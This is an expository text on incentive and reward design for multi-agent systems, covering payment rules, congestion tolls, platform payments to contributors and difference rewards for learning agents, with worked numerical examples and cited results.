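Even a modest private cost can make a good design fail. In the two-agent coverage game, the equal-share rule works because agent 2 joins agent 1 on x for a credit of ½, and agent 1 then moves to y. Suppose the credit is money and agent 2 spends 0.6 on fuel whenever it takes part. Agent 2 then no longer joins, agent 1 has no reason to leave x, and the bad equilibrium returns.

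The designer could raise all the payments by a little over 20%, but would then pay the agents more than their work is worth. The scale of the utilities makes no difference to programmed agents, but it matters when agents weigh payments against their own costs and someone has to fund those payments.

### Can the payments add up to the welfare?

People who produce something together often expect to share all the proceeds. Among rules of the form f(j), only equal share always distributes exactly the welfare. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden prove this with a single resource of value 1. The j agents using it receive j·f(j) in total, which must equal the welfare w(j) for every j, so f(j) = w(j)/j.

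A better rule therefore sometimes pays out less or more than the welfare. Gairing's rule pays two agents on the same resource a total of about 84% of its value. Someone outside the group has to keep the other 16%, because splitting it between the two agents would turn the rule back into equal share. For large groups, this would lower the guarantee from 63% to 50%. In the earlier example with two vehicles, the best rule pays out more than the welfare when both go to the same target, so it needs a subsidy.

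### Sharing profits and credit

Payments can also depend on more than the number of agents. Augustine, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games*, study workers who each join one of several companies. Each company's profit is a monotone submodular function of its workforce. The paper compares three ways to pay n workers:

| Scheme | What a worker receives | Share of profit paid out | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
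|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair value | Marginal contribution to the current team | At most all of it | At least 1/2 | Optimal |
| Labour union | Contribution given only the colleagues who arrived earlier | All of it | At least 1/2 | Optimal |
| Shapley | Average contribution over all orders of arrival | All of it | At least n/(2n−1) | Can be as low as (n+1)/(2n−2) |

Under the fair-value scheme, the owners keep whatever the workers don't receive. The labour-union scheme pays out the whole profit and still keeps the best allocation stable, which equal share can't do. It can also settle very quickly. If nobody has a job at first and the workers choose in turn, each worker's first choice is final, because later arrivals never reduce the pay of earlier ones. However, two workers with the same skills can earn very different amounts.

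Scientific credit is easier to adjust than profit, because prestige doesn't have to come out of a budget. Suppose three researchers can each work on problem s, worth 24, or problem t, worth 12, and each succeeds with probability ½. If those who solve a problem share its credit equally, the game is the same as an earlier vehicle game. All three work on s, for a welfare of 21, but the best division has two on s and one on t, for a welfare of 24.

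The scientific community can correct this by treating t as if it were worth 18. A researcher alone on t then expects a credit of 9, compared with 7 for each of three researchers on s. One of the three therefore moves to t, and the best division becomes the only equilibrium. The same method works whenever all researchers are interchangeable, but someone has to know in advance how many should work on each problem.

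Another solution gives all the credit for a problem to the most famous researcher who solves it. Each researcher then has to consider only those who are more famous, and their expected credit is what they add to the work of those researchers. If everyone can work on every problem, these choices lead to the best division of researchers among problems, and nobody has to calculate it beforehand. If researchers have different options, the result can again be as low as half the optimum.

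### Tolls on congested roads

Drivers want short journeys, and a road authority can't change that, but it can charge tolls. In *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, each driver minimises their own delays plus tolls, while the authority wants to minimise total delay. The toll on a road can depend on how many drivers use it.

If the delay on each road grows linearly with the number of drivers, the total delay in the worst equilibrium without tolls can be 2.5 times the minimum. The best tolls reduce this factor to 2. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower factor unless P = NP, even if it chooses every driver's route.

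The general limit comes from a formula much like the one for concave welfare. If a road with x drivers has a delay of ℓ(x) for each of them, the factor is

ρ = max E[P · ℓ(P)] / (x · ℓ(x)), over x = 1, 2, 3, …

where P is a Poisson variable with mean x. For ℓ(x) = x, the average of P² is x² + x, so the ratio is 1 + 1/x, which is highest at x = 1 and gives 2. For ℓ(x) = x², the factor is 5. These factors are much lower if congestion adds little to the delay on an empty road. If each driver adds only 1% to a road's fixed delay, good tolls keep the total delay within about 1% of the optimum.

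To calculate the tolls, the authority first solves a convex optimisation problem for the whole network, in which it can split each driver among several routes. It must therefore know every road and every driver's possible routes. Tolls that use only local information do almost as well, with factors of 2.012 for linear delays and 5.101 for quadratic ones.

In 1920, Arthur Pigou proposed charging drivers for the delay they cause others. These tolls lead to the optimum if each driver has a negligible effect on traffic. If individual drivers have a larger effect, the tolls can be worse than having none.

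For example, driver 1 can take roads z and y₁, or only y₂. Driver 2 can take z and y₂, or only y₁. The delay on z is one minute per driver, and the delay on y₁ and y₂ is 1.5 minutes per driver. In the only equilibrium without tolls, driver 1 takes y₂ and driver 2 takes y₁, for a total delay of 3 minutes.

With Pigou's tolls, both drivers may also stay on their longer routes. Each then has a delay of 3.5 minutes and pays a toll worth 1 minute for z. A driver who switched alone would share a road with the other driver and have a delay of 3 minutes and a toll worth 1.5 minutes. The sum is 4.5 minutes either way, so neither has a reason to switch, and the total delay is 7 minutes. These tolls give drivers the same incentives as if each wanted to minimise the total delay, so they have the same weakness as the common-interest utility.

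The model measures tolls and delays in the same units, which assumes that all drivers value their time equally. A toll that diverts a driver who values an hour at $20 may not divert one who values it at $60.

### Paying people who can stay away

Contributors to an online platform can decide not to take part. In the model of Anagnostides and colleagues, a platform has a fixed budget B, and a set S of contributors gives it a value v(S), which is monotone and submodular. Contributor i has a private cost c_i and takes part if the payment covers it. The platform sees who takes part but doesn't know the costs. It must commit to a payment rule that keeps total payments within B, and it aims to make v(S) as high as possible. The benchmark is the set with the highest value among those with a total cost of at most B, which only someone who knew all the costs could identify.

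One simple rule pays each contributor in proportion to their marginal contribution:

payment to i = B · [v(S) − v(S without i)] / v(S).

The payments stay within the budget because marginal contributions add up to at most v(S). Someone outside S gains by joining exactly when

(1 − c_i/B) · v(S with i) > v(S).

Joining is therefore profitable exactly when it raises the function

Φ(S) = v(S) · Π (1 − c_i/B), with the product over all i in S.

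The same is true of leaving, as long as v(S) is positive. If every cost is below B, contributors who keep making profitable changes therefore eventually reach a pure equilibrium. Φ always rises when a contributor's utility does, but unlike the potentials in earlier sections, it needn't change by the same amount.

Let λ be the highest individual cost as a fraction of the budget. If contributor i stays out at an equilibrium S, joining would add at most v(S) · c_i/(B − c_i) to the value. Now add this up over the members of the best set who are missing from S. Their costs total at most B, and each B − c_i is at least (1 − λ)B, so together they would add at most v(S)/(1 − λ). The equilibrium therefore reaches at least

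(1 − λ)/(2 − λ)

of the benchmark. This is 49.7% if no one's cost exceeds 1% of the budget, and 47.4% if the limit is 10%.

No deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half of the possible value. Suppose the budget is 100 and there are 18 equally valuable creators, nine with no costs and nine with a cost of 10.5 each. Their costs total 94.5, so the platform could afford all of them. But if the nine without costs take part, a tenth creator can expect at most 10, because the platform can't tell the ten apart and has to pay them the same. The others therefore stay out, and the platform gets half of the possible value. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the limit also applies to rules that treat identical contributors differently.

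In this example, the agents' contributions add up, so every equilibrium would be optimal if the agents were programmed to maximize their marginal contributions. The loss comes entirely from their private costs.

### Shapley payments that never settle

A platform might prefer to divide the whole budget in proportion to Shapley values. Anagnostides and colleagues mention Parallel, a startup building a search engine for AI agents. It pays publishers and other creators according to estimated Shapley values when agents use their work.

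With a fixed budget, such payments may leave no pure equilibrium. The following example is one of theirs, rescaled to whole numbers. The budget is 60, and there are four contributors:

| Contributor | Value alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 |
| 3 | 48 | 12 |
| 4 | 41 | 20 |

Some of their work overlaps, which lowers the total value by 2 if contributors 1 and 2 both take part, by 5 for 2 and 3, by 10 for 2 and 4, and by 31 for 3 and 4. Contributor 3 always wants to take part. Suppose contributor 1 is also in:

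1. Contributor 2 joins and receives 10.4, just above its cost. This lowers contributor 1's payment from 17.6 to 14.6, so contributor 1 leaves.
2. Contributor 4 joins for 20.5. Contributor 2's payment falls to 9.5, so contributor 2 leaves.
3. Contributor 1 returns for 15.4. Contributor 4's payment falls to 19.6, so contributor 4 leaves, and the cycle starts again.

In every other combination, someone also wants to join or leave. The fixed budget causes this. When contributor 2 joins, contributor 1's Shapley value falls only from 20 to 19, but the total value rises from 68 to 78, so each unit of value earns less. If the platform had no fixed budget and paid the Shapley values themselves, an equilibrium would always exist.

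Payments based on marginal contributions give this game two equilibria. Contributor 3 takes part with either contributor 1, for a value of 68, or contributor 2, for a value of 60. The highest possible value is 78.

Shapley payments can still be useful without a pure equilibrium. If contributors use no-regret learning and λ is below ½, both payment rules guarantee a long-run average value of at least (1 − 2λ)/2 of the benchmark. The average can exceed the benchmark, because the contributors' total cost may be above the budget in some rounds and below it in others. The guarantee for learning contributors also matters under marginal-contribution payments, where finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete.

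### Where payments stop working

If a single contributor's cost equals the whole budget, that contributor may be indifferent and stay out, so no deterministic rule can guarantee any positive fraction of the benchmark. Anagnostides and colleagues avoid this by choosing at random between the marginal-contribution rule and a rule that selects a single contributor. The expected value at equilibrium is then at least a third of the benchmark, whatever the costs. The best known guarantee for an auction in which contributors have no reason to lie about their costs is about 26%, but it doesn't require them to find an equilibrium.

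Harmful contributions are a harder problem. If spam lowers the platform's value but costs nothing to produce, spammers have no reason to stay away unless the platform can charge them for taking part, so no rule with nonnegative payments has a positive guarantee.

Paying creators who can each make many different things is also much harder. Suppose one creator could make any of m videos. The platform could offer the whole budget for reaching a target value, but it doesn't know the creator's costs. If the target is too high, the creator makes nothing, and if it is too low, the creator stops early. With any deterministic rule, the guarantee falls at least as fast as 1/m. If the platform instead draws the target at random from a list in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before, the guarantee falls only as 1/log m, and no rule can improve on this rate.

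### Rewards for agents that learn

Agents trained by reinforcement learning try actions and repeat those that bring high rewards. They need not have costs of their own, but they must learn how their actions affect their reward. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, consider systems without central control in which each agent runs its own learning algorithm. The traditional solution, a "team game", gives every agent the common objective W as its reward.

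In a large team, this reward is very noisy. Suppose 100 agents each choose at random between an action that adds 1 to the welfare and one that adds nothing. An agent's own choice changes W by 1, but the choices of the other 99 make W vary with a standard deviation of about 5. The agent would have to try each action about 200 times before the difference in average reward was twice its standard error. With 10,000 agents, it would need about 20,000 trials of each.

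The "difference reward" removes this noise by subtracting what W would have been if the agent had taken some default action:

D_i(a) = W(a) − W(default action, a_−i).

In the example, the other agents' contributions cancel out, so a single trial of each action is enough. If the default is to take no part, D_i is the agent's marginal contribution. Wolpert and Tumer's "wonderful life utility" is the same idea, and Piliouras and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to the utility in Vetta's basic systems.

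The difference reward therefore helps agents learn, but it has the same bad equilibria as the team game. In a coverage game, a designer could instead use Gairing's credits as rewards. Like the difference reward, these credits exclude noise from agents on other resources, and they guarantee 63% of the optimal value at equilibrium.

Wolpert and Tumer tested further payoff functions in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* and found that these could perform significantly better than their earlier ones, which had already outperformed the team game.

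Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combine difference rewards with potential-based reward shaping, which gives agents extra rewards to guide their learning without changing the Nash equilibria. Shaping normally requires knowledge of the task, but one of their two new reward functions takes the guidance from the second term of the difference reward, which is the welfare without the agent's action.

The agents can't observe that second term directly, because it describes something that didn't happen. In a resource allocation game, an agent can calculate its marginal contribution from w and the value and number of users of each of its resources. In other problems, the designer may need a simulator or a learned model of W.

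### When agents maximise their reward only roughly

Small mistakes weaken the guarantees only slightly. Suppose switching could raise no agent's utility by more than a factor of 1 + α. For workers who receive their marginal contributions, Augustine and colleagues prove that the total profit is then at least 1/(2 + α) of the optimum. With α = 0.1, the guarantee is 47.6% instead of 50%. The agents' total utility is at most the welfare, so their possible gains add up to at most α times the welfare. The same argument applies to Gairing's rule, where an α of 0.1 lowers the guarantee from 63% to about 59%.

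The agents don't have to get close to an equilibrium to earn nearly half of the optimal profit. Augustine and colleagues consider a process in which the worker with the most to gain always moves next, which requires someone to work out who that is. As long as the total profit W is below half of the optimum W*, the workers' possible gains add up to at least W* − 2W. At least one of the n workers can therefore gain 1/n of this, and each move raises the total profit by at least the mover's gain. Within (n/2) · ln(1/ε) moves, rounded up, the profit reaches (1 − ε)/2 of the optimum. For 100 workers and ε = 0.01, this takes at most 231 moves, even in games where reaching an equilibrium could take exponentially long.

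Agents that all react strongly at the same time can do much worse. For example, a very large number of drivers might choose each day between two identical roads, each with a delay proportional to the p-th power of its traffic. If everyone takes whichever road was faster yesterday, all the traffic moves back and forth between the roads, and the delay is always 2^p times what it would be with an even split, or 16 times for p = 4.

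Piliouras and colleagues prove that standard gradient-based learning can cause the same loss if drivers respond too strongly to the delays they experience. The guarantees for no-regret learning don't cover this case, because drivers who keep switching roads have high regret. A driver who stayed on one road would have it empty every other day. So a designer has to check that the learning steps are small enough before relying on those guarantees.

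### When the designer has to estimate the welfare

If the designer knows w but is unsure of the resource values, the guarantees weaken only a little. Suppose all agents use the same estimates, each within 10% of the true value. The original guarantee then applies to the estimated welfare, which is between 90% and 110% of the true welfare in every allocation. The guarantee for the true welfare is therefore at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of the original one. For Gairing's rule, this is 52% of the optimum, regardless of the number of agents.

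It is harder if the designer has to estimate W as a whole. Suppose the estimate is within ε of the true welfare for every allocation, and the agents use it to calculate their marginal contributions. At an equilibrium of the estimated game, an agent could truly gain at most 2ε by switching. For monotone submodular welfare, Vetta's proof then gives

W(a) ≥ ½W(a*) − nε.

Estimation errors add up across agents. With ten agents and an error of 0.5% of the optimum, the guarantee falls from 50% to 45%. Accurate estimates can also require a lot of data. If each observation of an allocation's welfare is a noisy number between 0 and 1, a standard bound requires about 106,000 observations to estimate that welfare within 0.005 with 99% confidence.

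Pokhriyal, Jain and Aggarwal (2026), in *Multi-Agent Combinatorial-Multi-Armed-Bandit framework for the Submodular Welfare Problem*, study a central learner that must learn the welfare function while allocating items. In each round, the learner divides N items among M agents and observes only a noisy measurement of total welfare. It first tests many allocations, then uses the estimates to choose one for the remaining rounds. Over T rounds, its total shortfall from 1 − 1/e of the optimum grows roughly as T^(2/3). The average shortfall per round therefore approaches zero, but halving it takes about eight times as many rounds.

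The constants in this result are very large. If the estimates are off by ε, the bound on the loss is (4MN + 2M) · ε for M agents and N items, which is 820ε for ten agents and 20 items. The analysis also allows for testing up to (MN)^8 allocations, or more than 10^18 in this example. Pokhriyal and colleagues show that learning is possible in principle, but their guarantee has little practical value for problems of this size. It also doesn't cover agents that choose their own actions, because the learner assigns all the items.
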